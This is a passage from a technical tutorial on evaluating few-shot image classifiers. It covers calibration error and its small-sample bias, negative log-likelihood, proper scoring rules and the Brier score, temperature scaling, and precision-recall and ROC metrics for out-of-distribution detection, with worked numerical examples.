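Few-shot papers differ in how they compute ECE. Zhang and colleagues propose MetaQDA, which describes each class by a mean and a spread and learns a prior over both beforehand. They compute ECE with 20 bins and report it with and without temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number. They test accuracy on 600 episodes with 15 queries per class, but they don't specify whether they pool predictions across episodes to compute ECE or average it over episodes. It appears to be pooled, because MetaQDA's lowest ECE is 0.45%. For a classifier with its accuracy of about 73%, chance alone would keep a per-episode average at around 3%, even with only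 one bin per episode.

Snell and Zemel almost certainly pool as well. They compute calibration on 3,000 episodes of at most 75 queries, and their best ECE is 0.005, again much lower than an average of per-episode ECEs could be. Ke and colleagues reuse these figures for comparison. They also use 3,000 episodes for their own models, after tuning a temperature on validation data.

*Bayesian Evidential Learning for Few-Shot Classification* (Linghu, Lou and colleagues, 2022) describes the other approach, averaging the ECE over all test episodes, but doesn't give the number of bins. The lowest ECE it reports is 0.11%, for a model with 48% accuracy on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet episodes. This is hard to reconcile with a per-episode average, because with 75 queries per episode, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 4%. An episode would need tens of thousands of queries to bring that down to 0.11%,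 and five miniImageNet classes have only 3,000 images between them. Perhaps the predictions were pooled across episodes instead, but a reader can't tell from the paper.

Linghu and colleagues compare their method with MetaQDA in a table. For 5-shot miniImageNet episodes, they list expected calibration errors of 3.59% and 2.03% for two versions of their method and 13.86% for MetaQDA. Each result comes from a different network, and the MetaQDA figure is without temperature scaling. Zhang and colleagues also report 2.92% for MetaQDA with a smaller network, and 0.45% for that network with temperature scaling. MetaQDA therefore looks much worse than the newer method at 13.86% and much better at 0.45%. A fair comparison requires the stored predictions of both methods, so that one program can bin and pool them in the same way.

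### Equal-mass bins and class-wise error

Equal-width bins work poorly for few-shot classifiers when most confidences are similar. On clean Omniglot, a good classifier's confidence is nearly always close to 1, so almost all predictions fall in the top bin and the rest of the diagram depends on a handful of queries. Equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of predictions, avoid this. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) recommends placing bins where the classifier's outputs concentrate, because the estimates are less biased than with uniform bins, some of which may be almost empty. It also warns of numerical problems when outputs are very close to 0 or 1, because the edges of neighbouring bins then nearly coincide. If hundreds of confidences round to exactly 1, their assignment to bins is arbitrary.

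Equal-mass bins don't remove the small-sample bias. The 15 bins of five in the earlier example were equal-mass bins.

ECE measures calibration only for the predicted class. A user who also needs the other probabilities, for instance to rule out a dangerous diagnosis, can compute a class-wise error, which compares the probability given to each class with how often that class is the true one, then averages the differences over the classes. In few-shot evaluation, class 3 may be a pug in one episode and a school bus in the next, so predictions should be grouped by the actual test class rather than by position in the episode.

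Class-wise calibration error also tends to be smaller than ordinary ECE. Model A from the first section gives 0.9 to its predicted class and 0.025 to each of the other four, and is right 60% of the time, so its ordinary ECE is 0.30. If the true class is equally likely to be any of the other four when the model is wrong, each of them is correct 10% of the time, which is 0.075 above its predicted probability. The class-wise error is then (0.30 + 4 × 0.075)/5 = 0.12. Both values describe the same predictions, so the two kinds of error should be reported in separate columns.

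### Estimators that correct for chance

The simplest way to handle the small-sample bias is to measure it by simulation. The simulation keeps the model's confidences but replaces the real outcomes with random ones, in which each prediction is right with a probability equal to its confidence. Repeating this a few hundred times and averaging the ECE, computed with the same bins and pooling, estimates the score that a perfectly calibrated model with these confidences would get on average. If the real ECE is no higher than that, the test gives no evidence of miscalibration.

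Debiased estimators subtract the effect of chance within each bin. They work with squared gaps, because the expected size of a squared chance error has a simple formula. For a bin with n predictions and accuracy a, the corrected value is

(a − conf)² − a(1 − a)/(n − 1)

If four predictions out of five are right at a confidence of 0.6, the squared gap is 0.04 and the correction is 0.8 × 0.2/4 = 0.04, so the result is zero. With three right out of five, the result is −0.06. Individual values can be negative, but for a perfectly calibrated classifier they average exactly zero. The estimator is therefore useful for few-shot tests, where corrected values can be averaged over many small episodes without accumulating bias. In the example with cars and dogs, the average would be close to 0.04, and its square root would be close to the true error of 0.20, which pooling hides.

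*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* compares seven estimators on simulated models with realistic spreads of confidence. For perfectly calibrated models, a kernel density estimator, which replaces the bins with smooth curves, had the lowest bias, but it did very badly in more realistic cases. A debiased estimator with equal-mass bins had the next lowest bias, clearly lower than that of the "sweep" estimator, which uses as many bins as it can while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. According to the paper, the choice between the debiased and sweep estimators depends on how miscalibrated the user expects the model to be. Users often expect serious miscalibration under distribution shift, so the ranking for perfectly calibrated models isn't enough to choose between the two.

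*V-ECE* (2026) instead splits the data into two parts, using the first to learn how the model's probabilities should be corrected and the second to measure the error. For the ordinary absolute error, the first step only has to identify the direction of the miscalibration, overconfidence or underconfidence, at each confidence level. Because these directions are fixed before the second step, chance errors in the new data can't all count as positive. A wrong direction lowers the estimate in proportion to how miscalibrated the model is at that point, so a poor fit makes the model look better calibrated than it is. For few-shot tests, the two parts should consist of different episodes, because queries that share a support set also share its errors.

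Other methods soften the bin edges. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, lists smooth ECE and an adaptive ECE among the methods that address binning bias. Bohdal and colleagues let each prediction belong partly to several bins, which makes the error differentiable, so gradient descent can reduce it. They use this version to tune training settings on validation data. Soft binning doesn't remove the effect of chance in a small episode.

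### A useless classifier with zero ECE

A classifier can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence never varies, as Model B did in the first section, and no estimator can change that. In the extreme case, the classifier ignores the image and gives each of the N classes a probability of 1/N. In a 5-way episode with 15 queries per class, its confidence is always 0.2. If the program breaks the tie by always picking the first class, it is right on exactly 15 of the 75 queries, or 20%, so its ECE is zero.

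A 5-way classifier that gives every class a probability of 0.2 and always predicts the same class has an ECE of zero, both in a single episode and on the pooled predictions, because balanced classes make exactly one fifth of its answers correct. Its per-episode average is therefore also zero, compared with 0.17 for a perfectly calibrated classifier whose confidence is 0.6. On queries from unseen classes, every answer is wrong, so ECE equals the average confidence. The classifier's ECE on these queries is 0.2, the lowest possible for any 5-way classifier.

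Real classifiers can have an ECE near zero while doing no better than chance. Snell and Zemel trained RelationNet, a few-shot classifier that learns how to compare images instead of using a fixed distance, on miniImageNet and tested it on bird photographs with severe Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 20.00%. Its Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities and the right answer (1 for the true class and 0 for the others), was 0.800. Giving each of the five classes a probability of 1/5 produces the same score, 0.8² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.80, so RelationNet's ECE on these images must have been close to zero. A Bayesian version of MAML had nearly the same accuracy, 21.39%, but a Brier score of 1.039, because it was confident in its wrong answers. The prototypical network had a Brier score of 0.779 and an accuracy of 32.30%, the only one of the three well above chance, but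 its ECE could at best have matched RelationNet's.

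## Computing and reading negative log-likelihood

Unlike ECE, NLL also rewards a classifier for telling the classes apart. For n queries,

NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the classifier gave to the true class of query i. A query costs nothing if that probability is 1, 0.69 if it is 0.5, 2.30 if it is 0.1 and 6.91 if it is 0.001. To turn an average back into a probability, compute exp(−NLL), the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the true classes. The prototypical network of Willette and colleagues had an NLL of 1.245 on clean 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet episodes and 0.832 with five examples per class, which correspond to probabilities of 0.29 and 0.44.

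NLL is an average over queries and needs no bins. For episodes of equal size, pooling the predictions therefore gives the same result as averaging the episode scores. Small episodes make NLL noisy but don't bias it upwards the way they bias ECE.

### Why the true probabilities score best

If 70% of pictures with a certain blurry look show pugs and the other 30% show Newfoundlands, a classifier that reports 0.7 for pug on these pictures has an expected NLL of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61. This is the lowest possible expected NLL for these pictures. Reporting 0.9 raises it to 0.76, and reporting 0.5 raises it to 0.69.

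A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. Let ℓ(p, q) be the expected loss from reporting p when the true probabilities are q. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) defines the loss as proper if ℓ(q, q) ≤ ℓ(p, q) for all p and q, and strictly proper if equality holds only when p = q. NLL is strictly proper.

Some plausible scores are not proper, meaning that reporting the true probabilities does not always give the best expected score. Suppose there are two classes and the true probability of pug is 0.7. If the loss were 1 minus the probability assigned to the true class, reporting 0.7 for pug would give an expected loss of 0.42, while reporting 1 would give only 0.30, so the score would reward overconfidence. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, since reporting 0.51 or 0.99 for pug gives the same predicted class and therefore the same accuracy.

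*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) connects proper scoring rules to decisions. Any set of losses, such as the points for right, wrong and deferred answers in the first section, gives a proper scoring rule if we score the classifier on the decisions that minimize expected loss under its probabilities. That rule tests only one decision threshold. With two classes, NLL adds up such losses over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and penalizes mistakes at thresholds near 0 and 1 very heavily.

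### Splitting the score into three parts

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, split the expected value of any proper score into three parts. Let S be the probabilities that the classifier reports, C the true class frequencies among queries with the same report, and Q the true probabilities given the whole image. For NLL the split is

E[NLL] = E[KL(C‖S)] + E[KL(Q‖C)] + E[H(Q)]

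Here KL(q‖p) = Σ q ln(q/p) is the extra loss from predicting p when the true distribution is q, and H(q) = −Σ q ln q is the loss that remains when p = q. The first term on the right-hand side is the calibration error. The second is the information in the image that the classifier's output has lost, and H(Q) is the uncertainty that no classifier could remove using these images.

For example, suppose models A, B and C from the first section all pick the same classes, and C's probabilities are the best possible given the images.

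| Model | Calibration error | Lost information | Irreducible uncertainty | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 0.9) | 0.311 | 0.293 | 0.935 | 1.539 |
| B (always 0.6) | 0 | 0.293 | 0.935 | 1.228 |
| C (0.95 or 0.25) | 0 | 0 | 0.935 | 0.935 |

Recalibration can turn A into B, but it can't turn either into C, because a model that gives every query the same confidence provides no information about which queries are easy. Many papers merge the last two parts. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) calls the merged part refinement loss and notes that older work used the names sharpness and resolution, while calibration error was called reliability.

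A classifier can have a low ECE and a high NLL for several reasons. It may discriminate poorly between classes, or the images may be too damaged for any classifier to do better. The classifier may also assign wrong probabilities to the classes it didn't pick, which ECE doesn't measure. Comparing classifiers on the same queries helps, because the part of the NLL that no classifier could remove is then the same for all of them.

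In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) constructed such a case. They took an image classifier with 85.14% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and replaced every confidence with one constant, the accuracy measured on separate data. They spread the remaining probability evenly over the other 999 classes.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
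|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.14% | 9.42% | 0.654 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 2.59% | 0.568 |
| Constant confidence | 85.14% | 0.18% | 1.447 |

Judged by accuracy and ECE alone, the constant is much better than the original model. But its NLL is more than twice as high, because each wrong answer leaves the true class with a probability of about 0.00015, which adds a loss of 8.8. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report little besides accuracy and ECE, which aren't enough to detect this trick.

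Nobody knows Q for real images, but we can still estimate the calibration part of the NLL by fitting a recalibration function on separate data and measuring the test NLL before and after applying it. Ferrer and Ramos call the drop the calibration loss, and Berta and colleagues use the remaining NLL as an estimate of refinement loss. For model A, perfect recalibration would remove 0.311, or 20% of the score. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) raises the question of whether an ECE of 10 is a problem. The drop in NLL helps answer this because it shows how much the predictions would improve if the miscalibration were fixed, which ECE doesn't show. The estimate depends on the quality of the recalibration function, since a poor one leaves some of the miscalibration in the remaining NLL.

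### The score of a classifier that ignores the image

NLL has no upper limit, so a value such as 1.5 is hard to interpret without a baseline. The natural baseline is a uniform guess, which assigns probability 1/N to every class and always has an NLL of ln N. This is 1.609 for 5 classes and 2.996 for 20, so an NLL of 1.5 is only slightly better than the baseline in a 5-way test but about half the baseline in a 20-way test.

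Ferrer and Ramos recommend dividing NLL by the score of the best system that has no access to the input. That score is ln N when the N classes are balanced, as in most episodes. A well-calibrated classifier never gets a result above 1. If a classifier does, the user should either recalibrate it or replace it with the uniform guess.

A classifier's NLL can exceed ln N, the NLL of a uniform guess, even if its accuracy is far above chance. Suppose a 5-way classifier always gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9, splits the rest evenly among the other four classes, and is right half the time. Its accuracy is 2.5 times chance, but its NLL is 1.90, compared with 1.61 for a uniform guess. It would have to be right 58% of the time to score better than a uniform guess. With a probability of 0.99 it would need 73% accuracy, and with 0.9999 it would need 85%. Corruption lowers accuracy, so the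 NLL of a classifier that stays confident can easily rise above ln N, as it did for all six baselines in Willette and colleagues' 5-way 5-shot test on corrupted characters.

Such a classifier's predictions can still contain information about the class. If the one with 50% accuracy reported 0.5 instead of 0.9, its NLL would be 1.39, well below ln 5. But for anyone who takes them at face value, the probabilities it actually reports are worse than uniform ones.

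### Ten queries and one confident mistake

Suppose two 5-way classifiers each get nine out of ten queries right. The more confident one assigns the true class a probability of 0.9 on the nine queries it gets right and 0.0001 on the one it gets wrong. The less confident one assigns it 0.6 and 0.1, respectively.

- Bold: (9 × 0.105 + 9.210) / 10 = 1.02
- Cautious: (9 × 0.511 + 2.303) / 10 = 0.69

The bold classifier has a lower negative log-likelihood on nine queries but a higher total because of the tenth, which accounts for 91% of that total. Because of the logarithm, raising the true class's probability from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the loss by only 0.41, while each tenfold drop in that probability adds 2.30. If the bold classifier had given the true class a probability of 0.003 on the tenth query, its total would have been lower than the other classifier's.

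Now suppose that each classifier has the same confidence in its wrong answer as in its right ones, 0.9 for the bold classifier and 0.6 for the cautious one. The bold classifier then has an ECE of zero, and the cautious one has an ECE of 0.30. Under the policy from the first section, the bold classifier answers everything and gains half a point per query, while the cautious one always defers and gains nothing. So the classifier with the better NLL is worse for this user. NLL ranks the two correctly for a user who rules out any diagnosis with a probability below 0.001, because with the bold classifier that user would have ruled out the true diagnosis.

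A score that depends so heavily on rare errors is also noisy. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) recommends an interval of two standard errors on either side of the average. With ten queries, the bold classifier's score is 1.02 ± 1.8, which is too wide an interval to support a conclusion. The paper's formula assumes independent test points, but queries from the same episode are not independent, so it's safer to compute one NLL per episode and take the standard error over episodes.

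### Zero probabilities and clipping

If a classifier assigns zero probability to the true class of even one example, its NLL is infinite. Chidambaram and Ge encountered this with histogram binning and isotonic regression, two recalibration methods that can assign a class zero probability.

Rounding can also produce zero probabilities. In a feature space with 1,600 dimensions, such as the one Willette and colleagues use for miniImageNet, a prototypical network's logits can differ widely. If the true class's logit is 150 below the largest, its probability is about exp(−150), which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The correct negative log-likelihood for this query is about 150, but a program that computes the softmax before taking the logarithm returns infinity.

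Programs often avoid an infinite loss by clipping, which means raising any probability below some small ε to ε. This limits the loss on a query to −ln ε, which is 16.1 for ε = 10⁻⁷ and 34.5 for ε = 10⁻¹⁵. If 10% of corrupted queries reach the limit, they add 1.6 to the average with the larger ε and 3.5 with the smaller one. The choice of ε can change the same classifier's score by more than ln 5, the loss from guessing uniformly among five classes. Clipping helps the most overconfident classifiers most, because their loss stops growing once the probability of the correct class falls below ε.

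The remedy is to compute the loss directly from the logits z, as −z_true + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), after subtracting the largest logit from all of them to prevent overflow. *Lev-3B* (2026), which describes a compact model for decisions about computer logs, computes its scores from saved logits or unrounded probabilities for all the options. If a method outputs only probabilities and some are zero, a paper should state ε and how many queries it affected.

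### When to prefer the Brier score

The Brier score from the last section is also strictly proper, but it can't exceed 2 on a single query. A uniform guess over N classes scores 1 − 1/N, which is 0.80 for 5 classes and 0.95 for 20. Some papers, including Ferrer and Ramos's, divide the score by N, which turns the 5-class score of 0.80 into 0.16, so readers need to check which version a paper uses before comparing published values.

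In the ten-query example, if each classifier spreads its leftover probability evenly wherever the example doesn't specify the split, the Brier score is 0.19 for the bold classifier and 0.30 for the cautious one, the reverse of their order under NLL. The bold classifier scores worse on its mistake, 1.81 compared with 1.20 for the cautious one, but its lower scores on the other nine queries outweigh that difference.

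Ferrer and Ramos show the same kind of disagreement with simulated two-class data. They built an overconfident system, an underconfident one, and a perfectly calibrated one with a harder task. All three had the same NLL but different Brier scores, and the overconfident system had a better Brier score than the calibrated one. The two metrics disagree because the Brier score gives less weight to extreme decision thresholds. Ferrer and Ramos therefore recommend NLL by default and for high-stakes uses, where a predicted probability of 0.0001 must be accurate.

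The Brier score is the better choice when extreme errors are poor evidence of the classifier's quality. If 1% of the test labels are wrong and a good classifier gives those labels a probability of one in a million, they add 0.14 to its NLL but at most 0.02 to its Brier score. The Brier score also suits methods that output exact zeros, since it needs no clipping. In most other cases, one can report both scores without extra work. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) found in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that the two scores correlate strongly across many image classifiers, but they tested only on unshifted data, where extreme errors should be rarer. If the two scores disagree under corruption, the most likely cause is a few very confident mistakes.

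### Before or after tuning the temperature

Temperature scaling can change NLL substantially without changing any predicted labels. Ashukha and colleagues conclude that "comparison of the log-likelihood should only be performed at the optimal temperature." Otherwise, a method may achieve a lower NLL merely because its training happened to end at a better temperature, a difference that temperature scaling could have removed afterwards.

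They found that tuning changes how methods rank. On ImageNet, they averaged the predictions of several networks and then tried adding test-time augmentation, which also averages over altered copies of each image. Augmentation made the log-likelihood worse without tuning but better with it. In other comparisons, tuning removed much of the advantage of Bayesian networks over ordinary ones. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) likewise found that temperature scaling, averaging several models' predictions and averaging their weights can reverse which model looks better.

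One argument against tuning the temperature before scoring is that users get the system's raw probabilities. *Lev-3B* therefore uses raw probabilities for its main measure and a fitted temperature as a separate diagnostic. Tuning also removes part of what the test is meant to detect. In experiments by Ashukha and colleagues, the correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy was above 0.86 before tuning and above 0.95 after it, so the tuned score provides less information beyond accuracy.

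Under distribution shift, the negative log-likelihood after temperature scaling depends a lot on which data are used to fit the temperature. Ashukha and colleagues fit it on one half of the test set, score the other half, and average over five random splits. *Aggregating Soft Labels from Crowd Annotations Improves Uncertainty Estimation Under Distribution Shift* (2022) uses the same procedure. This is reasonable for unshifted data, but if the test images are blurred, the temperature is fitted on blurred images too. The resulting score is closer to the best that a single temperature could achieve than to what a user would get.

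A temperature fitted on clean validation data doesn't have this problem, and a user could make this correction in practice. Classifiers can still differ from one another and do badly under shift after such tuning. Willette and colleagues tuned the temperatures of all their baselines after training, and those classifiers still scored worse than a uniform guess on corrupted characters. It is therefore most useful to compare methods under shift after tuning every method's temperature on the same clean data, and to report the untuned NLL alongside for anyone who will use the model as it comes.

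### What a lower NLL does not prove

Deshpande and colleagues criticize two habits in using test log-likelihood, which is NLL with the sign reversed. One is to treat a better score as proof that a method has approximated Bayesian inference more accurately. This matters here because some few-shot classifiers, including that of Snell and Zemel, are approximately Bayesian. In one of their examples, a straight-line model is fitted to data whose noise varies in a way the model doesn't allow for. Under the exact Bayesian posterior, the slope lies between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability. Under the approximation with the best test score, the 95% interval is −0.29 to 1.99, which leaves the sign of the slope uncertain. This approximation scores better because its wider predictions happen to cover the noisy data.

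A model with a better log-likelihood can make worse predictions by other measures. In a comparison of two regression models on 395,000 test points, enough to make chance negligible, the model with the better log-likelihood had the larger typical error (1.025 against 1.000). The same can happen in classification. If the cautious classifier were only 80% accurate, its NLL would be 0.87, still better than the 1.02 of the bold classifier, which is 90% accurate. The bold classifier would be the better choice for someone who needs the most correct answers.

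## Measuring out-of-distribution detection with the precision-recall curve

Accuracy and NLL cannot be used to evaluate a classifier on a query from an unseen class, but the classifier can still mark the query as unusual. It does this by giving each query an OOD score, and the user flags all queries that score above some threshold. Most evaluations do not fix a threshold, and instead rank the queries by score and measure how close the OOD queries are to the top.

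### Four scores

The usual scores need no extra training, and a higher score means a more unusual query. z denotes the logits, p the softmax probabilities, f(x) the query's features and μ_c the prototype of class c.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Softmax score | 1 − maxₖ pₖ |
| Largest logit | −maxₖ zₖ |
| Nearest prototype | min_c ‖f(x) − μ_c‖ |
| Energy | −T ln Σₖ exp(zₖ/T), usually with T = 1 |

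Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, introduced the softmax score as a simple baseline. Their results show that badly calibrated confidence can still produce a good ranking. A handwritten-digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but its confidence was still higher for a randomly chosen digit than for a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time.

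One weakness of the softmax score, described in the first section, is that adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change it. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives an example with one familiar image and one from a dataset of house numbers. Their softmax confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

The prototypical network with prototypes at 0 and 1 on a line shows how the four scores differ for three queries: a typical one at 0.2, one at the midpoint, 0.5, and one far away at 10.

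| Score | Query at 0.2 | Query at 0.5 | Query at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Largest logit | 0.04 | 0.25 | 81 |
| Nearest prototype | 0.2 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Energy | −0.40 | −0.44 | 81 |

The softmax score ranks the far query as the most familiar of the three, which is a serious mistake. Energy ranks the halfway query as the most familiar because it adds up the closeness to both prototypes. In a prototypical network, the largest logit and the distance to the nearest prototype always rank queries in the same order, since each logit is a negative squared distance. MAML and Reptile have no prototypes, so only the softmax, energy and largest-logit scores apply to them.

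*Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes negative energy as a smooth approximation of the largest logit. At T = 1, the two differ by at most ln N for N classes, or 1.61 for five classes. If squared distances are in the hundreds, ranking queries by energy will therefore give almost the same order as ranking them by distance to the nearest prototype.

No detection score is best in every setting. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) recommends the largest logit for tasks with many classes, where similar classes split the probability and make the classifier appear uncertain even on familiar images. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) considers the temperature-scaled softmax score generally better than the largest logit because it uses all the logits. A comparison of classifiers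 should therefore use the same score for every classifier or report several scores.

### Which scores temperature can reorder

Dividing all logits by the same positive number doesn't change how examples rank by their largest logit, and it doesn't affect the distances. With two classes, it doesn't change how examples rank by softmax confidence either, because that confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits.

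With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change how queries rank by confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example with two queries, whose logits are (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). Their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512 at a temperature of 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at a temperature of 3, so their order flips. According to the paper, this should matter for very few inputs, because two queries have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. But raising the temperature from 1 to 3 swaps every pair that has equal confidence at some temperature in between, and there may be many such pairs.

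Even with two classes, changing the temperature can change how queries rank by energy. For example, if one query has logits (3, 0) and another has (2.5, 2.5), their energies at T = 1 are −3.05 and −3.19, so the first looks more unusual. At T = 0.5 they are −3.00 and −2.85, so the second does. Anyone who reports detection with the softmax score or energy should therefore state whether they computed it from logits before or after temperature scaling.

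### Precision, recall and the two areas

Suppose a test has three OOD queries and three familiar ones, and the score ranks the OOD queries first, third and fourth. Moving the threshold down the list flags one more query at a time. Precision is the share of flagged queries that are OOD. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of OOD queries that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of familiar queries that it flags.

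| Place | Query | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OOD | 1/1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | familiar | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | OOD | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | OOD | 3/4 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 5 | familiar | 3/5 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 6 | familiar | 3/6 | 1 | 1 |

AUPR is the area under the curve of precision against recall. It is usually computed as average precision, which multiplies each increase in recall by the precision at that point and adds up the results. In this example, average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3 = 0.81. Joining the points with straight lines gives 0.76 for the same ranking, so an AUPR from a small test needs to be reported with the method used to calculate it.

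AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against the false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a random OOD query ranks above a random familiar one, with ties counting half. The first OOD query outranks all three familiar ones and the other two outrank two each, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78.

Some papers also report the false-positive rate at a fixed recall, usually 95%. In this test, 95% recall means catching all three OOD queries, which produces one false alarm among the three familiar queries, a rate of 33%. This rate describes performance at a threshold someone might use, but it depends on a few queries near that threshold. With 40 OOD queries in an episode, 95% recall allows only two to be missed, so it's better to pool many episodes before computing the rate.

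### The choice of positive class

So far the OOD queries have been the positive class. If we instead treat the familiar queries as positive and read the ranking from the bottom, average precision rises from 0.81 to (1 + 1 + 3/5)/3 = 0.87. AUROC stays at 0.78, because the swap doesn't change which pairs of queries are ordered correctly.

*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) found that papers differ on which class they treat as positive, so figures with the same name are sometimes different metrics. The names AUPR-out (OOD positive) and AUPR-in (familiar positive) avoid the confusion. The false-positive rate also depends on this choice. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats familiar images as positive, so its figure is the share of OOD images that pass as familiar when the detector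 accepts 95% of the familiar ones. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) treats OOD images as positive. In the six-query example, the first convention gives a false-positive rate of 67% and the second gives 33%.

### The share of positives

If we now duplicate each OOD query, the test has six OOD queries and three familiar ones. Each copy has the same score as its original, so the two cross the threshold together. Precision at the three steps becomes 2/2, 4/5 and 6/7, and the average rises from 0.81 to 0.89 even though the detector is no better than before. AUROC is still 0.78 (14 of 18 pairs).

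If π is the share of positives, then

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

A random ranking flags both kinds of query at the same rate, so recall equals the false-positive rate and precision equals π, the fraction of queries that are positive, at every threshold. Its AUPR is therefore about π, while its AUROC is 0.5 regardless of π. An AUPR of 0.80 is well above chance if half the queries are positive, but no better than chance if 80% are.

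Readers need to know what random ranking would score to interpret an AUPR, and Hendrycks and Gimpel print this value next to every AUPR they report. With familiar inputs as positives, they report an AUPR of 88% for two very different detectors. One separated ordinary photographs from a mixture of scenes and noise, where random ranking would score 24%, and its AUROC was 96%. The other separated newspaper text from weblogs, where random ranking would score 86%, and its AUROC was 61%.

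*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by reinforcement learning, introduces a disturbance partway through each run. Comparing the data before and after the disturbance starts would give an uninformative detector an AUPR of about 0.668, so the benchmark compares matched times instead, which lowers the chance level to about 0.5. It recommends AUROC as the main measure and AUPR as a secondary one.

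Even when the shares are equal, a random ranking averages above 0.5 in a small test. Average precision weights the first few places heavily, and a lucky start raises it more than an unlucky one lowers it. With three OOD queries out of six, a random ranking averages 0.65, which makes the 0.81 less impressive. Kvinge and colleagues use episodes with 40 familiar queries and 40 from unseen classes, where a random ranking would average about 0.525 if one computed AUPR separately for each episode. AUROC doesn't have this bias, so a random ranking averages 0.5 in a test of any size.

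AUPR depends on the share of queries that are OOD, which is useful when that share is the same in the test as in the real application. A detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate has a precision of 90% if half the queries are OOD. If only 1% are, its precision is 8%, and a person reviewing its alarms would have to check eleven false ones for every correct one. AUROC would be the same in both cases. However, researchers rarely know the real share and usually pick one for convenience.

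### An excellent score for a ranking worse than chance

A toy experiment by Willette and colleagues shows how misleading AUPR can be. Each episode has two half-moon-shaped classes of points in a plane, with five labelled points per class. The experiment uses uniform random noise for the OOD points and energy as the detection score. ProtoDDU, a variant of the prototypical network that estimates the spread of each class's features, classified 96% of the in-distribution points correctly.

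| Method | AUPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 0.999 | 0.931 |
| ProtoSNGP | 0.995 | 0.684 |
| ProtoDDU | 0.976 | 0.119 |

All three have excellent AUPRs, but ProtoDDU's AUROC of 0.119 means that its score put a random pair of points, one in-distribution and one out-of-distribution, in the wrong order 88% of the time. ProtoDDU showed the same pattern on the other two toy datasets, with AUPRs of 0.969 and 0.972 and AUROCs of 0.175 and 0.072.

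An AUPR of 0.976 and an AUROC of 0.119 can occur together only if about 99% or more of the points are positive. A random ranking would then have an AUPR of about 0.99, so 0.976 is below chance. With 990 positives and 10 negatives, even the worst possible ranking, which puts all 10 negatives first, has an AUPR of 0.954 and an AUROC of zero.

An AUROC far below 0.5 is also a reason to check the score itself. Reversing ProtoDDU's ranking would give an AUROC of 0.881. Its energy therefore does carry information about which points are noise, but with the wrong sign, which was not apparent from the AUPR.

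### Three targets with one name

Papers use "OOD detection" for at least three tasks:

- **Corrupted images of known classes.** *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, calls a change in the inputs covariate shift.
- **Unseen classes.** The survey calls this concept or semantic shift.
- **Other datasets.** House numbers among photographs of animals, for example, differ in both class and appearance.

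A good result on one task is weak evidence about the others. A score that responds to blur can do well on corrupted images and fail on a sharp photograph of the wrong breed of dog. Results also depend on which data the queries are compared with. Kvinge and colleagues point out that a few-shot model tested on a new dataset works entirely outside its training distribution. If "OOD" meant unlike the meta-training data, every query in such a test would be positive and there would be no negatives to rank them against, so the support set is the more useful reference.

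### Should a detector flag a corrupted image that is still classified correctly?

Researchers disagree about whether corrupted images of known classes should count as out-of-distribution. In the full-spectrum benchmark described in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), they count as in-distribution, so the classifier should label them correctly and flagging them is an error. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) defends treating some of them as out-of-distribution. It argues that shifts range from harmless ones to artefacts that make the task impossible, and that a model should reject images with such artefacts.

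The scoring from the first section helps decide this: 1 point for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for deferring. Suppose a test has 100 clean queries and 100 corrupted ones, and the classifier gets 95 of the clean queries right. Its total score then depends on how many of the corrupted queries it gets right.

| Policy | 60 corrupted right | 90 corrupted right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | −25 | 125 |
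| Defer every corrupted query | 75 | 75 |
| Defer every wrong answer | 155 | 185 |

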